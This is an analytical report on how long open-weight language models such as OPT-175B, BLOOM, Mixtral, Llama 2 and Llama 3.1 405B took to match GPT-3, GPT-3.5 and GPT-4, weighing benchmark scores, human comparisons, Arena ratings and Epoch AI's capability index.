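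The team gave every model the same prompts, with five worked examples where the test allowed it. All questions in a test used the same examples, and the team ran everything three times with different sets to see how much the choice of examples affected the results. Besides accuracy, it measured six other properties, such as how well a model handled typing errors. It ranked the models on accuracy by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that a model wins.

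Le Scao and colleagues, summarising the HELM results for base models in their own paper, placed BLOOM roughly level with davinci, the original GPT-3, and behind OPT-175B. That puts OPT-175B ahead of GPT-3 on a test that Meta did not design or run. Liang and colleagues describe OPT-175B as one of the most accurate models overall. GLM-130B is harder to place because it did not supply the probabilities that some tests need, so it has no score on them. It was among the most accurate models at judging whether film reviews were positive.

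The ranking varied by skill. OPT-175B and BLOOM were among the five best models at predicting ordinary English text, though this partly reflects familiarity, since some of the five had trained on the Pile, which was also one of the test collections. OPT-175B scored 29.4% on a set of artificial reasoning puzzles, making it the second-best text model, ahead of davinci, BLOOM and GLM-130B. But it scored 50.1% at recognising toxic comments, about the same as random guessing.

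HELM also showed how much these comparisons depend on the test method. On HellaSwag, OPT-175B scored 79.1% when the team presented each possible answer separately and compared the model's probabilities for them. When the team listed all four answers together, as in an exam, the score fell to 30.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3's results also vary with the method. Brown and colleagues had reported a HellaSwag score of 78.9%, while EleutherAI measured 63.5% for davinci. On MMLU, EleutherAI found that comparing the full text of the answers, rather than their letters, raised scores by about as much as going from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters. A gap of one or two points between GPT-3 and a rival therefore means little unless the same people tested both in the same way. HELM did that, although its team had to assume that OpenAI did not change davinci during the tests.

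### The 23-month verdict

The most widely used figure for this lag comes from Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier completed in December 2022. Cottier put it at 23 months, from GPT-3's publication in May 2020 to OPT-175B in May 2022.

The figure depends on Cottier's definition of replication, which is training a new model from scratch, with an identical architecture, that performs within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3, averaged over the 14 benchmarks available for both, so it only just passed. Cottier called the threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it partly because Meta's paper described OPT as comparable to GPT-3. This makes the argument a little circular, because Meta's claim about its model helped set the standard for judging it.

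Cottier had counted OPT-175B as a successful replication of GPT-3, but readers soon objected that people who used OPT found it much worse than GPT-3, and that some thought it was even worse than GPT-NeoX-20B. Cottier replied that OPT-175B would probably not qualify if the project were done again.

A second finding from the same study holds up better. Cottier was 90% confident that, as of November 15, 2022, nobody could immediately download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. BLOOM was available but not clearly better. Rethink Priorities judged that GLM-130B was probably better but required approval, though another passage of the same summary lists it among the models that anyone could download. OPT-175B was neither clearly better nor immediately available. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get its weights, but all of them needed Meta's approval.

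Companies that kept their models private caught up much faster. By December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, Google's London-based laboratory DeepMind had a better model, called Gopher. DeepMind did not publish a paper about it for another year. Cottier identified nine GPT-3-class models that came before OPT-175B, and none of their developers made the weights widely available. The 23 months therefore measure how long it took for someone to both build such a model and share it.

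### Whether LLaMA is the better end date

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, almost 33 months after GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, despite being less than a tenth of its size. This was largely because it was trained for longer on more text. These are some of the scores they reported, in per cent, beside those published for GPT-3. The prompts included no examples for the first seven tests, five for MMLU and 64 for Natural Questions.

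| Test | GPT-3 | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 60.5 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.0 | 80.1 | 82.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 79.2 | 84.2 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 73.0 | 77.0 |
| ARC Easy | 68.8 | 74.8 | 78.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 51.4 | 52.7 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.6 | 56.4 | 60.2 |
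| MMLU | 43.9 | 46.9 | 63.4 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 29.9 | 31.9 | 39.9 |

The 13-billion-parameter model wins on seven of the nine benchmarks, but several of the margins are too small to mean much, because a different evaluation method can shift scores by similar amounts. The largest margin, on BoolQ, reflects GPT-3's poor score more than LLaMA's strength. GPT-3 did about as well there as a model that always gave the more common answer. If the 13-billion model were the only evidence, the case for LLaMA would be stronger than the case for OPT but still open to dispute.

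However, the same release included LLaMA 65B, and the catch-up date depends on the best model released. LLaMA 65B beats GPT-3 on all nine tests, by almost 20 points on MMLU. Differences in prompting could not plausibly reverse all nine results. February 2023 is therefore the right end date for anyone who wants to be sure the open model was better.

A standard that excludes OPT-175B for its access restrictions also excludes the official release of LLaMA. By that standard, BLOOM is the first candidate for a match with GPT-3, and the first model clearly better than GPT-3 came after LLaMA but no later than Llama 2 in July 2023.

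### OpenAI had already moved the target

Part of the disagreement over OPT arose because "GPT-3" had come to refer to more than one model. About seven weeks before Meta published OPT, OpenAI had updated GPT-3 with text-davinci-002, which was good at following instructions, while OPT was bad at it. Someone who compared OPT with the "GPT-3" available through the API later that year was quite likely comparing a base model with an instruction-tuned one.

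HELM shows how large that difference was. Text-davinci-002 was the most accurate of the 30 models overall and came first on all nine question-answering tests. On some others, nothing else was close:

| HELM test | text-davinci-002 | Next-best text model |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 62.0% | 36.2% (Anthropic-LM, 52 billion parameters) |
| Artificial reasoning puzzles in plain language | 65.1% | 29.4% (OPT-175B) |
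| BBQ (questions designed to reveal social bias) | 89.5% | 48.4% (T0++, 11 billion parameters) |

On GSM8K, the school-mathematics test, text-davinci-002 solved 35% of the problems and OpenAI's programming model code-davinci-002 solved 52%. No other model got above 16%. OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B had therefore roughly matched the original 2020 GPT-3 but were still far behind the models OpenAI was selling. Liang and colleagues credited the three models with greatly reducing the gap between open and non-open models over the previous year, but found that the best non-open models were still consistently ahead on all the core tests.

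HELM suggested that instruction tuning explained much of text-davinci-002's lead, since the only other large instruction-tuned model in the study, from Anthropic, also did very well with just 52 billion parameters. But OpenAI had not disclosed text-davinci-002's size or training data, so HELM could not separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of a better base model. LLaMA was also a set of base models, and comparing it with the original GPT-3 does not show whether it had matched OpenAI's newer models.

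### The defensible lags

For the GPT-3 of 2020, the answer depends on how good the open model has to be and who must be able to get it:

| What counts as catching up | First model | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within about 2% of GPT-3's published scores, weights available to approved researchers | OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 months |
| About level with davinci on HELM, weights available to anyone | BLOOM | July 2022 | 25 to 26 months |
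| Probably better than GPT-3, weights available on application | GLM-130B | August 2022 | 26 months |
| Clearly better on nearly every test, weights available to approved researchers | LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 33 months |
| Clearly better, weights available to the public and licensed for commercial use | Llama 2 at the latest | July 2023 | At most 38 months |

If matching GPT-3 means scoring at least as well on a stated test, OPT-175B falls just short on the average of published scores but qualifies on HELM, where one team tested both models under the same conditions. The best single estimate of the lag is therefore 23 months for approved researchers, who could use OPT-175B, and about 25 and a half months for everyone else, who had to wait for BLOOM. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper about four months sooner. Counting from that earlier date would lengthen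 all of these lags and put OPT-175B 27 months behind.

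## Matching GPT-3.5: Llama 2, Mixtral and a disputed date

Estimates of when open-weight models matched GPT-3.5 range from July 2023, with Llama 2, to July 2024, with Llama 3.1 405B. The usual date is December 2023, when Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B, about a year after ChatGPT. The earlier dates come from comparisons that the developers made in 2023, and the later ones come from subsequent retests of the models. Lags below are counted from ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, unless another start date is given.

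### Llama 2's near miss

Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023. The paper *Llama 2* (2023) compares the 70-billion-parameter base model with GPT-3.5 on three tests. Llama 2 scored 68.9% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, a school-mathematics test, it scored 56.8% against 57.1%. The gap was much wider on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, where Llama 2 scored 29.9% against 48.1%.

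Llama 2 solved about 49 of the programming problems and GPT-3.5 about 79. On a test of this size, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is roughly 5 percentage points, so a gap of 18 points is very unlikely to be luck. Llama 2 scored only slightly lower than GPT-3.5 on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta described it as close on those two tests but significantly behind on coding.

Meta copied its GPT-3.5 scores on these tests from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* instead of running the model itself. Falcon's and Mixtral's developers later used figures from the same report. Most of the 2023 claims about matching GPT-3.5 on exam-style tests therefore rely on one column of OpenAI's results, labeled only "GPT-3.5".

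### The human test of Llama 2-Chat

Meta had people compare the chat version, Llama 2-Chat 70B, with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 snapshot of the model behind ChatGPT. Both models answered about 4,000 prompts, some of them single requests and others longer conversations. Three people compared each pair of answers for helpfulness on a seven-point scale. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. If a tie counts as half a win, its share was just under 52%.

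Meta concluded that the two models were on a par, but it listed several weaknesses of the test. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, the area in which Llama 2 was furthest behind. The judges rated only the last answer in each conversation. They also disagreed a lot. On a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on the pair of models, and close contests such as this one were near the bottom of that range.

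Meta also had GPT-4 choose between the two models' answers on a separate set of prompts about helpfulness and safety. The final version of Llama 2-Chat won more than 60% of the time, a much bigger lead than human raters gave it. Later public voting favored the other model.

### Falcon-180B passes GPT-3.5 on four tests

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research organisation in the United Arab Emirates, released Falcon-180B on September 6, 2023. According to The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023), TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 graphics processors at once. The article ranked it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the task.

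That description fits the four tests in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) on which TII compared the three models. Falcon-180B beat OpenAI's published GPT-3.5 score on all four, by 5.5 points on WinoGrande but by only 0.6 on MMLU. In all four tests, the model chooses among given answers. On HumanEval, where it has to write a working program, Falcon-180B scored 35.4%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5.

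In the same paper, Falcon-180B scored 63.7% on ARC Challenge with no worked examples when the prompt contained only the question, and 83.5% when it also listed the possible answers. TII used the second format to compare Falcon-180B with GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had done so, but it gave Falcon-180B only two worked examples, while OpenAI had given 25 to GPT-3.5. The comparison is reasonable, but a lead of two or three points on such a test is only weak evidence that one model is better.

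Judged by MMLU alone, Falcon-180B matched GPT-3.5 after nine months. It gets less attention than Llama 2 or Mixtral in accounts of the catch-up, perhaps because it was so large. It had more than twice as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, but its scores were not much better.

### Mixtral and the first anniversary

Mistral AI released Mixtral on December 11, 2023, 376 days after ChatGPT. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) states in its abstract that the model matched or outperformed GPT-3.5 on every benchmark tested. The figures below are the developers' own for all three open-weight models, in per cent. Llama 2's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval come from Meta, and its other scores come from Mistral AI. A dash means the developer made no such comparison.

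| Test | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Falcon-180B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| HellaSwag | 85.5 | 87.1 | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 85.2 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| WinoGrande | 81.6 | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.2 |
| GSM8K | 57.1 | 56.8 | – | 58.4 |
| MBPP (short Python exercises) | 52.2 | 49.8 | – | 60.7 |
| HumanEval | 48.1 | 29.9 | 35.4 | 40.2 |

Mixtral is ahead of GPT-3.5 on five of the seven tests, almost level on WinoGrande, and 8 points behind on HumanEval. Jiang and colleagues left HumanEval out of their comparison with GPT-3.5 and reported Mixtral's 40.2% only in a separate comparison with Meta's models. Their coding test against GPT-3.5 was MBPP, on which Mixtral scored 8.5 points higher. Leaving out HumanEval makes Mixtral look better, but its deficit there is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be partly luck. The two models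 were probably closer on coding than either test suggests.

The evidence for Mixtral's chat version is stronger because it compares one chat model with another. In MT-Bench, a stronger model, usually GPT-4, gives marks out of ten for a chat model's replies in a set of two-part conversations. Mixtral's chat version scored 8.30, against 8.32 for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, the November 2023 snapshot.

Arena's ratings, which come from visitors' blind votes, agree. These were the ratings on December 22, 2023, eleven days after Mixtral's release:

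| Chat model | Arena rating | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1121 | 8.30 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 1117 | 8.39 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 1110 | – |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 1110 | 7.89 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 1105 | 7.94 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 1077 | 6.86 |

A four-point rating lead means Mixtral should win about 50.6% of votes against the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. That is effectively a tie, although Mixtral's developers described it as outperforming. Two slightly older open-weight models had already scored slightly higher than the March version. One of them, Yi-34B-Chat from the Chinese company 01.AI, came out on November 22, 2023. The Arena lag is therefore about a year for either version.

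These ratings also cast doubt on Meta's human test. Llama 2-Chat was 28 points below the March version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it should have won about 46% of votes against it, compared with the 52% Meta measured. The gap on MT-Bench was wider, at 6.86 to 7.94. Arena's visitors could ask for anything, and three of MT-Bench's eight categories are reasoning, mathematics and coding, but Meta's prompts included no coding or reasoning. In July 2023, Llama 2-Chat was probably about as good as ChatGPT for ordinary conversation and advice, but not for everything people used ChatGPT for.

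### The survey by Chen and colleagues

The broadest comparison from this period is a survey by Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary*, which they first published in November 2023 and revised in January 2024 to include Mixtral. They gathered results from other people's papers in which an open model had equalled or beaten ChatGPT. These are some of the scores they collected:

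| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 57.1 | 81.6 (WizardMath-70B) |
| HumanEval | 48.1 | 57.3 (WizardCoder-15B) |
| ALFWorld (acting in a simulated environment) | 41.8 | 59.7 (Lemur-70B-chat) |
| InterCode-CTF (hacking exercises) | 11.0 | 22.0 (Lemur-70B-chat) |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 7.4 | 5.3 (Lemur-70B-chat) |
| ZeroSCROLLS (long documents) | 36.7 | 37.7 (Llama-2-long-70B-chat) |
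| Open LLM Leaderboard (average of general tests) | 70.2 | 69.4 (Yi-34B) |

Most of the open-weight models that beat ChatGPT were specialists. WizardMath was trained for mathematics and WizardCoder for programming, and neither result shows that the model could replace ChatGPT in general use. A 13-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on mental-health text beat ChatGPT on nine of ten tasks in that field. Chen and colleagues concluded that Llama 2-Chat 70B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on some general benchmarks but trailed it on most others.

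Lemur-70B-chat is a version of Llama 2 trained further on a mixture of mostly code, and then on instructions about both text and code. Without special training for either test, it scored 66.3% on GSM8K and 61.0% on HumanEval, above GPT-3.5's published score on both. A general-purpose derivative of Llama 2 had therefore closed the coding gap in OpenAI's table before the end of 2023.

ChatGPT stayed ahead in safety, which Chen and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's large investment in human feedback. It was also far ahead on four other long-document tests, so the open-weight model's one-point win on ZeroSCROLLS was not typical.

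In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe the leads of WizardCoder and WizardMath as absolute improvements of 19.1% and 42.9%, but these are relative changes. The scores in their own table give leads of 9.2 and 24.5 percentage points. They also list Yi-34B above GPT-4 (29.7 against 23.6) on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test marked by another language model. Yi-34B is very unlikely to have been the better model, so a win over GPT-3.5 on that test is weak evidence that a model matched it.

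Chen and colleagues also point out that most of the models that beat GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned from the outputs of closed models or from extra expert annotation. They warn that such progress tends to reach a ceiling. Contamination is another risk, especially for models whose developers kept the pretraining text secret.

### The 2026 re-test

Cloutier and colleagues' re-test, published in August 2026, gives a much later date. Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 on their composite, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first open-weight model in the comparison to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo was Llama 3.1 405B, released 601 days (19.7 months) after ChatGPT.

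Llama 2's score on this composite was about 53% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, a surprisingly large gap. In the figures published in 2023, its score was 98% of GPT-3.5's on MMLU, 99% on GSM8K and 62% on HumanEval. Giving coding more weight can't explain the 53%, since even the HumanEval figure is higher. The scores in the re-test must have been quite different from the published ones.

There are several likely reasons. The composite uses MMLU-Pro, which is harder than MMLU and probably separates the two models more. The fourth test, TriviaQA, does not appear in Meta's comparison with GPT-3.5. Tests run in 2026 can use only the versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI still offers, which are probably later and better than the one in OpenAI's 2023 table. Llama 2 may also have lost marks for answering in the wrong format, a common problem with older models.

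The end date is less certain than the gap. Cloutier and colleagues chose the models by hand, and their account goes from Mixtral to 405B without mentioning Llama 3 70B, which Meta released three months before 405B. Since 405B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by more than 10 points, an earlier, weaker model might also have matched it. The 19.7 months are best read as an upper limit on this composite.

### GPT-3.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index

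The ECI puts the date between Mixtral and 405B. Epoch AI gives these scores in its October 2025 data:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B (base) | September 6, 2023 | 113.6 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | July 18, 2023 | 116.4 |
| Stable Beluga 2 | July 20, 2023 | 117.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (base) | December 11, 2023 | 118.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 snapshot | November 6, 2023 | 119.6 |
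| Llama 3 70B (chat) | April 18, 2024 | 122.0 |

Llama 3 70B was the first open-weight model to score higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, after 505 days, or 16.6 months. Five days later, Microsoft released two much smaller Phi-3 models, with about 7 and 14 billion parameters, that also scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their scores are another reason to doubt that open-weight models took until July 2024 to catch up.

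Falcon-180B scores almost three points below Llama 2 and six below GPT-3.5 Turbo on the index, although it beat GPT-3.5 on all four multiple-choice tests in TII's comparison. That lead evidently did not extend to the index's wider set of tests.

The true date on this measure could be earlier than April 2024, because some of the strongest candidates have no ECI score. Epoch AI lists Yi-34B (November 2023), Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B (February 2024), Databricks' DBRX (March 2024) and Mistral AI's larger Mixtral 8x22B (April 17, 2024) without one. All four came out before Llama 3 70B, though Mixtral 8x22B did so by only a day, and any of them might have matched GPT-3.5 first.

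### Why the measurements disagree

The disagreement is partly about which skills to test. By the second half of 2023, open-weight models were about as good as GPT-3.5 at multiple-choice knowledge questions, which made up most of the developers' comparisons, but they were worse at writing programs. Cloutier and colleagues give mathematics and programming half the weight in their composite score, so Llama 2 fares worse there than it would on the tests Mistral AI or TII chose.

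The coding score that open models had to match is uncertain. OpenAI's table lists GPT-3.5 at 48.1% on HumanEval, but *Discriminating Human-authored from ChatGPT-Generated Code Via Discernable Feature Analysis* (2023) cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT wrote correct code for 65.2% of the problems. The tests may have used different prompts, or OpenAI's figure may describe an earlier model in the GPT-3.5 series. Chen and colleagues list OpenAI's figure under the name GPT-3.5-turbo, which hides this uncertainty.

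The choice of target changes which models count as matching GPT-3.5. Code Llama 34B, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on code, scored 48.8%, just above the lower target and far below the higher one. WizardCoder and Lemur also pass only the lower target. OpenChat-3.5 is the only model in the survey above 65.2%. It has just 7 billion parameters and did not match GPT-3.5 on everything, so its score shows that a small model can be very good at one kind of test.

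GPT-3.5 Turbo also changed after its release. Its MT-Bench score rose by 0.45, from 7.94 for the March 2023 snapshot to 8.39 for the June one, which is five times the 0.09 by which Mixtral trailed the June version. The 16.6-month ECI lag is counted from ChatGPT's launch, but the model that Llama 3 70B matched was a still later version, the November 2023 snapshot. Counted from that snapshot's release, the lag is only 164 days, or 5.4 months. Most people want to know how long it took to match ChatGPT as it was at launch, but neither number measures that, and no ECI score exists for that version.

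The date is also uncertain because the ECI scores for Llama 2 and Mixtral are for their base models, while GPT-3.5 Turbo is a chat model. Epoch AI has no scores for the chat versions of Llama 2 or Mixtral, but it does have scores for both versions of two later open-weight models. The chat version of Qwen2.5-72B scores 4.0 points higher than the base model, while the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B scores 1.7 points lower. Mixtral's base model is 1.6 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2's is 3.2 points behind, so an improvement as large as Qwen's would have put both ahead.

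Many of the remaining differences are too small to interpret. Llama 2 70B scored 56.8% on GSM8K in Meta's test with eight worked examples and 53.6% in Mistral AI's test with five. Its score rose to 69.6% when Mistral AI had the model answer each question eight times and took the most common answer. Changes in method moved one model's score by 16 points, while the gap between Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 in Meta's comparison was 0.3 points. Likewise, Mixtral scored 59.7% on ARC Challenge with no worked examples and 85.8% with 25.

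The index isn't precise enough to settle the date either. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two early GPT-4 snapshots were about 7 and 13 points wide. If the ranges for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight models are similar, the gaps of 1.6 and 3.2 points are within measurement error. Mixtral and perhaps Llama 2 would then count as matches under Epoch AI's lenient rule. The ECI is therefore compatible with a date in 2023, even though the first open-weight model to score higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo is from 2024.

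### Four candidate lags

| Lag from ChatGPT | Model that ends it | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 months | Llama 2 70B | Near misses on knowledge and school mathematics count as a match, or Meta's human test is enough; coding does not matter |
| 12.4 months | Mixtral 8x7B | A tie in blind votes and on MT-Bench counts as a match; the target is GPT-3.5 Turbo as it was in the second half of 2023 |
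| 16.6 months | Llama 3 70B | The open-weight model needs a higher ECI score than the November 2023 snapshot; models without a score are ignored |
| 19.7 months | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics and programming make up half of the score; only the models that SemiAnalysis tested can end the lag |

All four lags depend on the starting date. Each is three months shorter if counted from the release of gpt-3.5-turbo, and about eight and a half months longer if counted from text-davinci-002. The text-davinci-002 date is hard to justify here, because almost none of these comparisons used that model as the target.

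Twelve months is the best supported of the four figures if GPT-3.5 means the chatbot that the public used. It is based on blind votes by people comparing two chat models on requests that the developers did not choose. Mixtral also roughly matched GPT-3.5 on most of the exam-style tests. The Llama 2 date is too early for anyone who used ChatGPT to write code, and the public votes suggest it is somewhat too early for general use as well. The two later dates show that Mixtral only narrowly matched GPT-3.5. Anyone who wanted an open-weight model that was clearly better had to wait until roughly April 2024.

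## Matching GPT-4: Llama 3.1 405B and the models that came close before it

Open-weight models took about 16 months to match GPT-4, from its release in March 2023 to the release of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Between April and June 2024, three smaller models each came within a third of a point of an early version of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and on some measures open-weight models did not match GPT-4o until December 2024.

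### Benchmark scores from Meta

Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) called 405B "the first frontier-level open source AI model". The accompanying paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), makes the more cautious claim that the model is on a par with leading models such as GPT-4 across a variety of tasks and close to matching the best.

Meta compared the chat version with rival chat models on 16 tests. Its "GPT-4" was a snapshot from January 25, 2024, which Epoch AI lists as a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, so 405B faced a later and probably better model than the original. These are 11 of the results, in per cent:

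| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4, January 2024 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 |
| MBPP EvalPlus (short Python exercises) | 88.6 | 83.6 | 87.8 |
| GSM8K | 96.8 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
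| ARC Challenge | 96.9 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 |
| Nexus (using software tools) | 58.7 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 91.6 | 85.9 | 90.5 |

405B beat the January GPT-4 on 14 of the 16 tests, tied on one and lost on one. Its largest lead, 11.3 points, was on multiple-choice questions about whole novels. Its next largest leads, 8.5 to 9.7 points, were on MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA, three of the hardest tests. On HumanEval, it solved four more of the 164 problems than GPT-4 did. It beat GPT-4o on nine tests and lost on seven, mostly by small margins.

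Where it could, Meta ran the rival models itself and used the higher of its own result and the published one, which favours the rivals. The newsletter article *The State of the Art Is Open* counted seven tests on which 405B was first or tied for first among the five largest models, but warned that differences in prompting make results on two of the 16 tests hard to compare.

Meta's results for the base model are less favorable. Meta compared them with scores for "GPT-4" without giving a date. The scores seem to be for the first version, since the MMLU figure of 86.4% matches the one *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) listed for GPT-4 in mid-2023.

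| Test | Llama 3.1 405B (base) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K | 89.0 ± 1.7 | 92.0 ± 1.5 |
| HumanEval | 61.0 ± 7.5 | 67.0 ± 7.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 96.1 ± 1.1 | 96.3 ± 1.1 |
| WinoGrande | 82.2 ± 1.8 | 87.5 ± 1.5 |
| DROP (reading that requires arithmetic) | 84.8 ± 0.7 | 80.9 ± 0.8 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. For a score S on a test of N questions, Meta used:

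margin = 1.96 × √(S × (1 − S) / N)

The 95% margin of error for a score of 0.61 on HumanEval's 164 problems is 7.5 percentage points, so the six-point deficit of Llama 3.1 405B's base model there could easily be chance. Its deficits on GSM8K and WinoGrande and its lead on DROP are too large to be chance. Taken at face value, the scores show that the base model was slightly worse than the first GPT-4. But the GPT-4 figures may describe a model that had already had some post-training, and the two companies may have prompted their models differently. The chat comparison is more informative because it compares finished products.

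Contamination may also have raised some of 405B's scores. Meta searched the pretraining text for eight-token sequences from each test, then compared the model's score on the clean questions with its score on the full test. It classed 41% of GSM8K as contaminated, but estimated that this had raised 405B's score by only 1.3 points. On WinoGrande it found almost no contamination and no benefit. The method produced no usable estimate for MMLU, MMLU-Pro or HumanEval, so contamination could account for part of those results.

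### Meta's human comparison

Meta wrote about 7,000 prompts for a blind test in which people chose between two models' answers. It aimed for 10% easy prompts, 30% medium and 60% hard. Unlike the prompts for Llama 2, these covered coding, reasoning, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. Some were conversations of two to 11 turns, in which people judged only the last answer. The teams building the model could not see the prompts.

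Annotators used a seven-point scale, and Meta counted a win only when they rated an answer "better" or "much better". An answer that was only slightly better counted for neither side. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives these percentages for 405B:

| Kind of prompt | Won against GPT-4, January 2024 | Lost | Won against GPT-4o | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24.1 | 23.6 | 22.1 | 24.8 |
| Reasoning | 20.5 | 26.0 | 16.8 | 30.1 |
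| Coding | 28.0 | 24.2 | 22.0 | 28.0 |
| Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese | 19.7 | 31.1 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| English conversations | 18.0 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 23.6 |
| Reasoning conversations | 25.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 27.4 |
| Coding conversations | 30.4 | 21.0 | 18.2 | 38.2 |

In an unweighted average of the seven rows, 405B won 23.7% of comparisons against the January GPT-4 and lost 22.8%. Against GPT-4o, it won 18.3% and lost 29.5%. If each undecided comparison counts as half a win, 405B's share was about 50% against GPT-4 and 44% against GPT-4o.

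Meta designed and ran this test, which is a reason for caution, although a company trying to flatter its model would be unlikely to have published the GPT-4o results. Meta also found that an answer's tone, length and structure strongly influenced the annotators. Even so, a tie with a 2024 version of GPT-4 on mostly hard prompts is good evidence that 405B had at least matched the March 2023 version.

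### Outside tests of 405B

Epoch AI, which had no stake in the model, reached similar conclusions. In a November 2024 study reported by TIME, it analyzed hundreds of models released since 2018 and arrived at the 16-month figure. Its *2024 Impact Report* named 405B and DeepSeek V3 as the first downloadable models comparable to GPT-4.

405B was also the model that matched GPT-4 on WeirdML, a coding test that is harder to prepare for because it is private. In each run, a model gets five attempts at a task, and only the best one counts. The score averages these best results over about five runs per task, then over the 19 tasks.

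For GPT-4, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used the June 2023 snapshot because no earlier version still on sale could take in enough text for the tasks. The lag is therefore 13.3 months from that snapshot's release, or 16.3 months from GPT-4's original release. The finding applies only to the models compared, so another open-weight model might have matched GPT-4 sooner.

### The near matches of spring 2024

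On the ECI, 405B has serious competition for the title of first match. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 125.6 and the June 2023 version 122.1. These are the open-weight models closest to them:

| Model | Released | ECI | Months after GPT-4's release | Months after the June 2023 snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (chat) | April 18, 2024 | 122.0 | 13.2 | 10.2 |
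| DeepSeek-V2 | May 7, 2024 | 125.3 | 13.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2-72B (chat) | June 7, 2024 | 125.5 | 14.8 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (chat) | July 23, 2024 | 125.7 | 16.3 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (chat) | July 23, 2024 | 128.1 | 16.3 | 13.3 |

Llama 3 70B fell short of the June version by less than 0.2 points, and DeepSeek-V2 comfortably passed the June version 19 days later. DeepSeek-V2 and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B missed the March version by 0.3 and 0.1 points. If only an equal or higher score counts as a match, Llama 3.1 405B and the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B were the first to match the March version, on July 23.

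Differences this small are not meaningful by themselves. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the March version is more than 12 points wide. When Epoch AI re-estimated the index in May 2026, the March version gained 0.4 points and the June version lost 0.3, although neither model had changed. Both revisions are at least as large as the gaps between GPT-4 and the two open models, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2-72B. This is why Epoch AI's rule counts DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up, after about 14 months.

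Llama 3.1 405B's lead of 2.4 points over the March version is also well within the uncertainty range, so the index alone cannot show that it was better. The case for 405B is stronger because Meta's benchmarks, the human comparison and WeirdML agree with the index. For DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2-72B, the index is the main evidence here. The index supports a lag of anywhere from 14 to 16 months, and 16 is the safer figure for anyone who wants the match confirmed by several methods.

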